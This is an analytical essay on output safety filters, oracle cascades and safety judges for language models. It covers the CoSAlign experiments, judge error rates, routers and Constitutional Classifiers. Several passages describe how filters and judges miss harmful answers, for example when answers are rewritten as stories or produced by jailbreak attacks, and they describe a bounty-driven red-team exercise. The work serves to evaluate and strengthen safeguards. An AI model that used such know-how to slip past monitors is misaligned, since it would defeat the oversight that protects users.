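An operator who gives harm a high weight could still want this filter. At λ = 10, the fine-tuned model alone scores about zero on seen configs, no better than a model that refuses everything. The self-filter raises the score to about 0.13.

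It is less clear why the filter blocked so many good answers, and Zhang and colleagues give no breakdown. A plausible reason is that a chat model tends to overuse the label "unsafe" when asked to judge. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) reports this tendency in instruction-tuned models not specifically trained as safety judges, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that the CoSAlign researchers started from.

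Jiang and colleagues generated new answers to the CoSApien prompts with another small model and used various filters to label them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached an F1 of 81.4 out of 100, and 94.6 after they fine-tuned it to judge answers against written configs. Model size was therefore probably not what limited the self-filter, although these F1 scores do not show how well the fine-tuned judge would have filtered the CoSAlign model's answers.

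The self-filter also uses computing time. It is instructed to reason about each of the eight risk categories before giving a label, and this reasoning could be as long as the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues do not report compute or latency for any of their filtered systems.

### Self-filters on other models

Zhang and colleagues also added self-filters to models that they had not trained with CoSAlign. The SFT model in the next table is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that another group trained with SFT but not preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o. The scores are published figures, and the last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

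| Model | Configs | Score alone | Score with self-filter | Catch rate | False-block rate | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama SFT | Seen | 0.165 | 0.164 | 10% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Llama SFT | Unseen | 0.108 | 0.113 | 12% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Seen | 0.182 | 0.171 | 20% | 8% | 4.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Unseen | 0.091 | 0.095 | 48% | 9% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Seen | 0.275 | 0.254 | 69% | 11% | 4.4 |
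| GPT-4o-mini | Unseen | 0.212 | 0.209 | 76% | 8% | 1.4 |

On seen configs, 17.9% of the SFT model's answers were both helpful and unsafe. When the model filtered its own answers, it caught only a tenth of these, so the score barely changed. An oracle filter raised the score from 0.165 to 0.306.

GPT-4o-mini was a much better judge, yet its filter lowered the score on both kinds of config. On seen configs, only 1.3% of its unfiltered answers were helpful and unsafe, while 35.0% were helpful and safe. In 2,000 responses, the filter removed about 18 harmful answers and 80 good ones. This is the base-rate effect again. The filter's ratio of false blocks to catches was better than the CoSAlign model's, but there was so little harm to catch that the filter needed a higher λ to break even. The break-even figures for GPT-4o-mini and Llama Instruct are rough because each depends on fewer than about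 20 caught answers.

The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of Llama to remove its safety training. More than a third of its answers on seen configs were helpful and unsafe, and its score was −0.094. Adding the self-filter changed none of the published figures, on seen or unseen configs. The simplest explanation is that the training that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests also stopped it from labelling harmful answers as unsafe. This would be an extreme case of a filter missing the same harms as the model it checks. The model may instead have failed to follow the labelling instructions. An oracle raised the model's score to 0.080, still well below the unfiltered SFT model's score.

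GPT-4o is only an apparent exception, because it was both filter and judge and worked from the same instructions in both roles. With GPT-4o as its own filter, the score rose from 0.264 to 0.271 on seen configs and from 0.212 to 0.229 on unseen ones. The share of answers that were both helpful and unsafe fell to zero, and no good answers were lost. The filter agreed with the judge because they were the same model, so this is in effect another oracle result and is no evidence that GPT-4o can filter its own answers without error.

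### Fine-tuning against a perfect filter on a weaker model

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CoSAlign beats even a cascade with an oracle filter. Their most striking evidence is the human evaluation on CoSApien, which used the annotator's own safety labels as the oracle.

| System | CoSA-Score | Helpful and safe | Helpful and unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama SFT with five worked examples | 0.363 | 64.5% | 23.5% |
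| Llama SFT with self-filter | 0.402 | 64.0% | 19.0% |
| Llama SFT with oracle filter | 0.580 | 64.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama Instruct with CoSAlign | 0.597 | 77.0% | 8.0% |

If this result held up, it would mean training can achieve more than any filter could add to a weaker model. That is possible in principle because training can turn refusals and poor answers into good ones, which a filter cannot do.

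But the lead of 0.017 is small and could easily be due to chance. Over 200 prompts it amounts to 3.4 points, less than the value of four fully helpful answers. The standard error of each score is about 0.03 to 0.04, based on a rough calculation from the published rates.

The systems also started from different models. The researchers used the best-performing set-up for each method, so CoSAlign started from Meta's Instruct model, while the oracle filtered answers from the SFT model. Some of CoSAlign's lead could come from its better starting model.

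The comparison also depends on the harm weight λ. The fine-tuned model gave 25 more helpful and safe answers than the oracle cascade, but it also gave 16 helpful and unsafe answers, while the cascade gave none. If the fine-tuned model's safe and unsafe answers were equally helpful on average, the cascade scores higher once λ exceeds roughly 1.2. An operator who gives harm slightly more weight than helpfulness would therefore prefer the cascade, if such a filter existed.

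CoSAlign-Test allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers also applied CoSAlign to the SFT model. On seen configs, the SFT model scored 0.352 after CoSAlign training and 0.306 with an oracle filter instead. On unseen configs, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.236 and 0.230. By the same calculation, the order reverses at a λ of about 1.9 on seen configs and 1.1 on unseen ones.

Fine-tuning has a much larger lead for the Instruct model. CoSAlign raised the model's score on seen configs from 0.182 to 0.408, while an oracle filter raised it only to 0.201. For the oracle filter to score higher, λ would have to be about 5.5. Llama Instruct was very cautious, so only 2.0% of its answers were helpful and unsafe, and just 23.7% were helpful and safe. A perfect filter therefore had almost nothing to remove, while CoSAlign more than doubled the share of helpful and safe answers.

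The result reverses with a more permissive model, the copy of GPT-4o that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to refuse less. On seen configs, 51.9% of its answers were helpful and safe and 24.1% were helpful and unsafe. They did not put an oracle filter behind it, but the published figures imply a score of about 0.42 with one, again assuming that safe and unsafe answers were equally helpful. GPT-4o after CoSAlign's SFT stage scored 0.361 without a filter, so the oracle cascade would have scored higher even at λ = 1.

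That comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning. OpenAI's service did not support DPO on GPT-4o, and DPO had removed most of Llama's unsafe answers. The service also offered only LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Using LoRA for both stages on Llama lowered its score on seen configs from 0.408 to 0.280.

These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper. Fine-tuning easily beats an oracle cascade when the original model refuses too much, because a filter cannot supply answers that the model refused to give. When the original model is helpful and its main fault is helping with disallowed requests too, a perfect filter can match or beat fine-tuning. No operator has a perfect filter, and the self-filters in this experiment were far from perfect.

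### How far the self-filter result generalises

On CoSApien, the self-filter did better than on the larger test. It caught about 9 of 47 harmful answers (19%) and blocked only one of 129 good ones (under 1%), raising the SFT model's score from 0.363 to 0.402. At these rates, the filter would be worth adding at any λ above about 0.1.

The prompts may explain the difference. Many of the allowed requests in CoSApien are innocuous, such as asking whether the hero of a role-playing game would prefer ramen or a burger, and even a poor judge is unlikely to flag the answers. In CoSAlign-Test, many of the allowed requests concern violence or theft that the config permits, so the filter has to classify an answer as risky and still let it through.

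Zhang and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model with a filter on CoSApien. The finding that a self-filter makes that model worse therefore comes only from CoSAlign-Test, which has unusually risky prompts and uses GPT-4o as the judge. If the self-filter had also blocked fewer than 1% of the fine-tuned model's good answers on CoSApien, it would have needed to catch only about 7% of the harmful ones to raise the score.

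Later studies have reused parts of the experiment without repeating the comparison of filters. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) adopts the CoSA-Score and the helpfulness instructions but judges safety by majority vote among three open-source classifiers. Jiang and colleagues used the CoSApien configs to compare ways of training a model. Both studies use different judges or scoring scales from the original, so their scores are not directly comparable with 0.408 or 0.597.

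Si and colleagues ran newer models on CoSApien, also without a filter. They left out the 21 prompts that mix allowed and disallowed content because automated judges could not assess them reliably. These prompts are also hard for the models. In the original study, both the SFT model and the fine-tuned model still gave some unsafe answers to them, so the newer results may look better partly because the test was easier.

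One of the newer models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, scored 0.974 on prompts asking for risky content that the config allowed, excluding those that Si and colleagues treated as too dangerous for any config to permit. Average helpfulness cannot exceed 1, so unsafe help can have made up at most 0.013 of it on these prompts, and an oracle filter could have raised the score by no more than that. A filter with the 12.5% false-block rate that the Llama self-filter had on CoSAlign-Test would have lowered the score by about 0.12.

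On prompts asking for disallowed content, gpt-oss-120b scored exactly 0.000. The model may have refused all of them, which would leave a filter nothing to remove, or it may have given equal amounts of safe and unsafe help.

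## What an oracle cascade is an upper bound on

An oracle filter blocks every answer that the judge labels unsafe and passes every other answer. Its catch rate c is 1 and its false-block rate b is 0, so the score of a filtered system, (1 − b)S − λ(1 − c)U, reduces to S. An oracle cascade therefore scores exactly the safe help that the model already gives. The model alone scores S − λU, and the headroom is the difference:

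$$S - (S - \lambda U) = \lambda U.$$

The model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned had a headroom of 0.046 on seen configs at λ = 1. For an operator who sets λ to 10, the headroom would be 0.46, because the same unsafe answers would count ten times as much.

### What headroom tells a developer

Headroom is the most that a developer can gain by improving the filter while leaving the model alone. If λU is worth less than the computing a filter would use, there is no point in building one, however accurate it might be. A large headroom is weaker evidence, because a real filter may capture little of it. The share that a filter captures is its gain, λcU − bS, divided by λU:

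$$c - b\,\frac{S}{\lambda U}.$$

On seen configs, S was about ten times U, so at λ = 1 blocking 1% of the good answers used up about 10% of the headroom. This is why the self-filter lowered the score by 0.040, nearly as much as a perfect filter would have raised it.

Comparing the headroom for a filter with the possible gain from a better model shows which to work on next. For Llama Instruct on seen configurations, the headroom was only 0.019, whereas fine-tuning raised S by about 0.25. For the GPT-4o copy that refused less, the headroom was roughly 0.20, so a good filter would have helped a lot.

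A small test can badly understate headroom when λ is high. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 200 prompts, its true unsafe rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (by a common rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials). At λ = 99, if the unsafe answers at that rate were all fully helpful, the headroom would be about 1.5, which is more than the highest score any system can reach.

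Low headroom also doesn't mean that a system is good. A model that refuses everything has zero headroom, because its S and U are both zero and an oracle leaves its score at 0. A model that answers every allowed request perfectly and refuses the rest has zero headroom too. A developer therefore needs to look at S as well as headroom to tell whether a model has no harm left to remove or never gave any help.

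### Why no filter can do better, and what the proof assumes

No filter can beat the oracle, which passes every safe answer and replaces every unsafe one with a refusal. Passing an answer of helpfulness h adds h to the total if the answer is safe and subtracts λh if it is unsafe, while replacing it with a refusal adds nothing. The oracle therefore makes the best choice for each answer.

S is an upper bound only if the model is fixed and writes one answer per prompt, a refusal is the only possible replacement, and the judge's labels are correct.

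If the developer can change the model, S can change too, so a fine-tuned model could outscore an oracle cascade built on a weaker model. The best choice of model may also depend on the filter. With an oracle, the copy of GPT-4o that refused less would have outscored the ordinary version, so a model too permissive to release alone could be the better choice behind a very good filter.

Replacing blocked answers with something more useful than a refusal also raises the maximum possible score. If the system blocked 5.2% of answers and replaced them with safe answers that had a helpfulness of 0.5, the score would be 0.026 higher than S. Rewriting needless refusals, which an oracle filter lets through, could raise it further.

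### Drawing several answers

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a second attempt at the same prompt may succeed where the first failed. Suppose that, on every prompt, a model has a 50% chance of giving a good answer, meaning one that is both helpful and safe. The system draws four answers, and an oracle picks a good one if there is one. All four are bad with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the user gets a good answer about 94% of the time.

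Now suppose the model always succeeds on half of the prompts and never succeeds on the other half. Its average is still 50%, but more draws only repeat the same results, and the system stays at 50%. On a prompt with success probability p, k independent draws include a good answer with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Extra draws help most when every prompt has the same p, so with four draws and an average p of 50%, the result lies between 50% and 94%. A test that records one answer per prompt, like the CoSA experiment, cannot show where in that range a model falls.

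The same problem arises when each of several models gives one answer. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, proves that the models' separate success rates do not determine how often at least one of them succeeds. If two models each succeed half the time, at least one could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if they succeed on the same occasions, to 100%, if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. If ten models each succeed 10% of the time and their successes are independent, at least one succeeds 65% of the time.

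The gains were much smaller on real questions. Chen used 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 open models and assumed that the models' successes were independent. Letting an oracle choose from 11 answers, one from each model, beat committing to the best model for each question by 0.4 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science.

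An oracle that chooses among answers needs to recognise helpfulness as well as safety, because a pure safety filter would accept a refusal and stop drawing answers. A real checker that judges both still falls short of the oracle. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which calls the success rate with an oracle "coverage", found that coverage eventually exceeded 95%, while ordinary methods of choosing an answer stopped improving before 100 samples.

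A filter's errors can also cap the benefit of resampling. If half of a model's answers to a prompt are good and half are unsafe, and the filter blocks 10% of the good ones and 50% of the unsafe ones, then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or 64%, of the answers that pass are good. Drawing more answers won't raise that share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes the same limit in programming, where wrong code that passes the tests caps the accuracy of resampling.

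### When the judge is wrong

The oracle cascades in the CoSA experiment have a helpful-and-unsafe rate of 0.0% by construction, because the experiment used the same labels to choose which answers to block and to count which were harmful. The rate is therefore not evidence that the cascades are safe.

Suppose the judge misses one unsafe answer in ten and never flags a safe one. If the measured unsafe rate is 5.2%, the true rate is about 5.8%. The oracle blocks the 5.2% that the judge flagged and passes the 0.6% that the judge missed, which the experiment counts as safe and helpful.

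If the judge misses a share m of the unsafe help, the experiment adds mU to the score when it should subtract λmU. The measured score of the oracle cascade is therefore too high by

$$(1+\lambda)mU.$$

If the filter misses one case in ten, this comes to about 0.01 at λ = 1 for the fine-tuned model on seen configs. At λ = 99 it is about 0.51, which is more than the measured score of 0.454. Oracle cascade scores are therefore least trustworthy for operators who care most about harm.

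False alarms distort the result in a different way. Suppose the judge also flags one good answer in twenty. Good answers greatly outnumber unsafe ones, so about 2.7 of the 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the oracle's blocks, would be good answers blocked by mistake. A filter that labelled every answer correctly would be better than this oracle, but the experiment would score it lower because it would pass answers that the judge had wrongly labelled unsafe.

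Resampling gives the judge more chances to miss an unsafe answer. If every answer a model gives to some prompt is unsafe, and the judge independently misses each one with a probability of 10%, the chance that it misses at least one in four draws is 34%. When it misses one, the system shows that answer to the user and records a success.

### How often safety judges disagree with people

Zhang and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4o mislabelled answers in their main test. People agreed with 89.8% of the automatic risk labels in a sample of 600, but those labels described prompts, not answers. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the human evaluation on CoSApien broadly supports GPT-4o's results, but that evaluation used different prompts and configs, so it cannot give a miss rate for the larger main test.

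Other studies have compared judges directly with people. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three people. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked GPT-4o-mini on 200 answers. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 855 answers from AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks.

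| Judge | Unsafe answers labelled safe | Safe answers labelled unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% |
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1% | 17% |

One miss in ten is therefore a realistic assumption, though far from universal. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. An oracle that used GPT-4o-mini's labels would miss harmful answers. One that used Claude Sonnet 3.5's labels would mostly exaggerate the headroom, since people considered 112 of the 287 answers Claude flagged to be safe. *SARSteer* (2025), which studies models that take audio input, also found that a judge flagged too much, with 43 false alarms and 3 misses in 500 answers.

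The 12% for GPT-4o-mini may be too low for ordinary traffic. The researchers selected 100 answers that it had labelled safe and 100 that it had labelled unsafe. 13 of its 14 errors were among the answers labelled safe, which would normally far outnumber those labelled unsafe. A newer model is not necessarily a better judge. On the same answers, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with people 82% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4o-mini.

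Writing style also affects judges. When Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers as stories, human labels stayed the same, but the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful answers but raised more false alarms. This is a problem for the publisher in the CoSA example, whose users ask for fiction.

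Judges do worst on the output of deliberate attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its panel of automated judges passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. One of the attacks generates many responses and keeps those the judge rates as most harmful, so it tends to select the judge's false alarms. The study provides little evidence about how often the judge missed harmful responses, because people labelled only flagged responses.

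Scoring the cascade with a second judge would remove the guaranteed zero, but it might not reveal all the missed harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. When all the other judges mislabelled a response, the remaining one usually mislabelled it too.

Some disagreement comes from different interpretations of "safe". In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same responses. The models' safety labels were fairly similar for requests about violence and other overt harms. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, labelled most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The study cannot show which judge was right because it has no human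 labels. A more precise config might settle many of these cases.

The most direct remedy is for people to check a random sample of the answers the oracle passed. If about 0.6% of those answers are unsafe, a sample of 500 should contain about three. Finding three would be enough to show that the true rate isn't zero, but not to measure it precisely.

### The best decision with the information available

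Researchers also use oracles to study systems that save computing by combining a small model with a large one. In the set-up of Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, the small model runs first and a deferral rule decides whether to run the large one. If the models cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per request and the rule defers a share D of requests, the average cost is

$$c_1 + D c_2.$$

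The aim is to get the highest quality within a budget. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the quality of the two models' answers to a request x, and let μ be the amount of quality that one unit of computing must buy. The best rule is to defer when

$$\mathbb{E}[q_2-q_1 \mid x] > \mu c_2.$$

This rule is Bayes-optimal, meaning it makes the best use of the information available at the time. An oracle would use the actual difference in quality instead of the expected one.

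Systems can't compute the true expectation, so a common substitute is Chow's rule, which defers when the small model's confidence in its answer is low. Gupta and colleagues call the rule remarkably hard to beat for classification but show that it works poorly for generated text. A long answer has a low total probability because it has many tokens, so the rule defers too many long answers. Averaging over the tokens can overcorrect and defer too many short ones. A guard model that outputs a single label of "safe" or "unsafe" largely avoids this length problem.

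The same reasoning gives a more realistic ceiling for a safety filter. The best policy still blocks an answer when its probability of being unsafe exceeds the operator's indifference point, 1/(1 + λ), but that probability is conditional on only what the filter can read. If 100 equally helpful answers look identical to the filter and 10 of them are unsafe, an oracle passes the 90 safe ones and scores 90. At λ = 1, the filter does best by passing all 100, which scores 80. At λ = 20, passing them all would score −110, so the filter does best by blocking them all, which scores 0.

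An input filter often has this problem, because the model may answer the same request safely one time and unsafely another. An output filter that reads everything the judge reads could in principle match a consistent judge exactly. If it falls short of the oracle, the cause is its own mistakes, which better training might reduce.

### Oracle routers

A router sends each request to one of several models, and an oracle router picks a model whose recorded answer was correct whenever there is one. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares routers on more than 400,000 recorded results from 33 models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores of 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for the oracle. The best router therefore achieved about a sixth of the oracle's gain over the best single model.

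*The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers and found that they reached similar accuracy, far below the oracle's. The paper attributes this to a lack of information, since a router must predict which model will succeed before seeing any answer. More training data, larger encoders and end-to-end training added only 1.24 percentage points on average.

No router can match an oracle router's full lead, because the oracle chooses after seeing which answers were correct. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) separates out the unreachable part in a test of three models. Always using the best model gave 96.1% accuracy, and committing to the best model for each problem would have given 97.4%. Counting a problem as solved if any of the three models solved it gave 98.0%. Luck also affects oracle scores. For one pair of models, an oracle based on a single answer from each could score from 95.2%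 to 98.0%, depending on which answers the researchers had kept.

Oracle routers can also look better than they are because of the "optimizer's curse", in which the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) applies a correction for this. A safety oracle with a correct judge avoids this bias because it accepts or blocks one actual answer. With a noisy judge, there is a similar bias because the oracle keeps harmful answers that the judge has mislabelled as safe.

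### SafeRoute and its oracle

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies routing to a multi-stage filter of two guard models, the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. Its oracle uses the larger guard only when the smaller one is wrong and the larger one is right.

| Filter | F1 on WildGuardMix | Share of cases using the larger guard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smaller guard | 67.0 | 0% |
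| Larger guard | 70.5 | 100% |
| Oracle choice between them | 81.0 | 5.09% |

The oracle beats the larger guard because the smaller one is sometimes right when the larger one is wrong. It still errs when both are wrong, so its score is an upper bound for methods that choose between these two guards, and a different guard could exceed it. The oracle also saves no computation, because each choice requires running both guards and having the true label.

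To build a usable router, the researchers ran both guards on labelled examples and marked each one 1 if only the larger guard was right and 0 otherwise. Few examples were marked 1, so they added seven paraphrases of each example to the training set. The router is a small neural network that takes the smaller guard's final internal state as input, much as an activation probe does, and predicts the mark.

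The router's F1 for finding the cases worth escalating averaged 49.6 across six test sets, compared with 34.7 for escalating whenever the smaller guard was uncertain. Uncertainty can be a sign that the smaller guard is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the larger one would do better. With the router, the filter was about as accurate as the larger guard and ran faster. On WildGuardMix, that accuracy would leave it roughly ten points below the oracle.

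Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the router can fall behind:

$$R_{\text{router}} \le R_{\text{oracle}} + M\sqrt{P(\text{wrong choice})}.$$

Here R is the average prediction loss and M measures how much the two guards' losses typically differ. The gap must shrink to zero as the rate of wrong choices does, but the square root makes the guarantee weak even when wrong choices are rare. On WildGuardMix, a router that never used the larger guard would choose wrongly in 5.09% of cases. The bound on its extra loss would still be 0.23M, and its F1 would be 14 points below the oracle's.

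The router's main limitation is that it has no information about how the larger guard would classify an answer. When the researchers also gave it the larger guard's internal states, its accuracy improved, but the system became slower than running the larger guard on everything.

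## How real filters perform around trained models

At λ = 1, the self-filter in the CoSAlign experiment did worse than no filter. A separately trained filter should do better because it has learned from many labelled examples of what to block and is less likely to repeat the model's own mistakes. Some do much better, but others catch almost nothing that safety training has missed, or block so many harmless requests that few operators could use them.

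### How training caught up with filtering

In 2020, filtering clearly worked better than safety fine-tuning. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried two uses of the same safety classifier on BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot. In the first, the classifier filtered both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and the system changed the subject if either was flagged. In the second, the researchers used the classifier to find offensive exchanges in the training data, replaced the replies with a change of subject, and fine-tuned the chatbot on the result. This version ran without a filter.

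Three people then judged the replies to 180 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The original BlenderBot replied safely 55.0% of the time, the fine-tuned version 75.6%, and the original with the filter 87.2%. A second filter, also trained on provocative conversations with chatbots, reached 94.4%. It changed the subject in 0.3% of replies in ordinary conversation, compared with 2.6% for the first filter, so better training data reduced both kinds of error.

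The researchers did not add a filter to the fine-tuned chatbot. They did anticipate the problem with oracle filters, warning that a system judged by its own classifier "will appear to be perfect", so they had people score the filtered versions.

Two years later, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected a much larger set of nearly 39,000 provocative conversations and used some of them to train a model that scores answers for harmlessness. They built one system that drew 16 answers to each message and kept the two with the best scores, a method called rejection sampling. They trained another with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the scorer as the reward model.

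The people attacking these systems rated rejection sampling the hardest to defeat at every model size, although the researchers suspected that it was often safe because it was evasive. The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters, the largest size, their harmlessness scores equaled those of rejection sampling. These scores are weaker evidence than the attackers' ratings because both methods were designed to get high scores from the model that produced them. Rejection sampling takes less compute to train than reinforcement learning but more to run.

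Neither study combined training with a check on the answers. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, did so with Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot from DeepMind. They trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning to give answers that people preferred and that followed 23 written rules. When in use, it generated eight answers, four of them with the help of web searches, and showed the one with the highest value of

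$$\sigma(r-\bar r)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here r is the answer's predicted appeal to users, $\bar r$ is the average appeal of answers in a validation set, and $q_i$ is the predicted probability that the answer follows rule i. σ is the same function as in DPO.

Of all the versions tested, the one combining reinforcement learning with this reranking pleased users most and best resisted attempts to make it break a rule, which succeeded in 8% of conversations. Reranking also made answers more popular regardless of how the model was trained, which a filter that only replaces answers with refusals could not do.

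However, the formula penalizes a single violation only lightly. With 23 rules, an answer that has a 1% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the rest loses 18% of its score. A slightly more appealing answer could therefore be chosen despite an obvious violation. Sparrow also reranked answers with the same reward models used to train it, so training and reranking probably missed some of the same violations. Neither helped much with several rules for which the researchers had less data, including those against stereotypes and medical advice.

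### A guard model around a safety-tuned chat model

Later systems usually generate a single answer and let a separate guard model block it. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement with and without safety training, providing the most direct early measurement of what a filter adds. Their filter, also called WildGuard, is a 7-billion-parameter model that reads both the request and the answer. They paired it with Tulu 2, an open chat model of the same size, and tested it on 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless prompts written in a similar style.

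Without protection, Tulu 2 complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts. Adding the WildGuard filter reduced this to 2.4%. Fine-tuning Tulu 2 on jailbreak examples, with no filter, reduced it to 2.3%, so training worked about as well as filtering on this test. Using both reduced it to 0.7%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 1.7%.

The researchers tried four other filters as well. The catch rates below are calculated from their compliance figures.

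| Filter | Catch rate, original Tulu 2 | Catch rate, fine-tuned Tulu 2 | Harmful prompts answered, fine-tuned | Harmless prompts refused, fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| WildGuard | 97% | 70% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 33% | 17% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aegis, strict | 84% | 61% | 0.9% | 16.8% |
| Aegis, permissive | 59% | 26% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| MD-Judge | 68% | 17% | 1.9% | 10.1% |

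All five filters caught a smaller share of the fine-tuned model's harmful responses than of the original model's. This would be expected if training mostly removes the blatant cases and leaves those that are also hard for filters to detect. The fine-tuned model complied with only about 46 harmful prompts, so each catch rate is rough, but the drop is too consistent across filters to attribute to chance. An operator who relied on MD-Judge's 68% catch rate on the original model would have overestimated the filter's value on the fine-tuned model fourfold.

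If every answer is equally helpful and refusals score zero, WildGuard achieved about two thirds of the gain an oracle filter would achieve on this mix of prompts at λ = 1. Llama Guard 2 achieved about 15% and the permissive Aegis about 11%. MD-Judge and the strict Aegis lowered the score because they blocked more good answers than harmful ones.

WildGuard's lead is probably smaller in general use. Rao and colleagues trained it partly on prompts made with the same method as the test prompts, and they fine-tuned Tulu 2 on a training set from the same source as the test. The test also favours filters because it has eight harmful prompts for every harmless one. With 100 harmless prompts for every harmful one and the same error rates, WildGuard would be worth adding only if λ were above about 30. That figure is uncertain because the rise in refusals from 1.2% to 1.7% amounts to about one prompt.

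### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from work on a much narrower problem, stopping people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) were particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every question in a subject, because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions.

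The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For example, it forbids help with buying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training then generated requests and answers of each kind. The researchers translated and paraphrased these and added automatically generated jailbreaks and ordinary harmless text. They then fine-tuned two language models on this data, one to filter inputs and the other to filter outputs.

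The output filter works while Claude is still writing. At each token it estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. If $z_t$ is the filter's raw score at token t, the probability used in training is

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s).$$

The second term is the highest probability so far. This matches how the system uses the filter, because one high score ends an answer and later low scores can't restore it. But with this term alone, each update depends only on the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. So the researchers started with ω at 0, where every token contributed, and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

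The prototype used filters based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard that same model. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. To succeed, an attacker had to get answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

None of the 113 reports that attackers submitted met this standard. Nine answered more than six questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best attacker managed six across all attempts.

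They also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different parts of the system. The model without safety training gave sufficiently detailed harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input filter to the safety-trained model reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%, so the output filter caught about three quarters of what the input filter had missed. The rates without filters are low partly because attackers had often changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the filters.

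Together the filters had a catch rate of about 96%, close to an oracle's, but they also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for any general-purpose service.

The researchers tested a second version of the filters on chemical weapons only. They listed many more kinds of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and built the filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is cheaper to run. The filters guarded an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from the filters' training, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

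Safety training alone looks far weaker here than in the first test, where attacks succeeded only 14% of the time. This is because the researchers kept only attempts that worked on a model without safety training and counted an answer as harmful if it covered a quarter of the expected topics. The tests therefore show how much the filters add to the same trained model, but not whether training got worse.

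Trained filters also beat prompted ones. The researchers tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter with simple instructions, with instructions to reason first, and with 32 worked examples. The filters fine-tuned from Haiku stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less than any of these.

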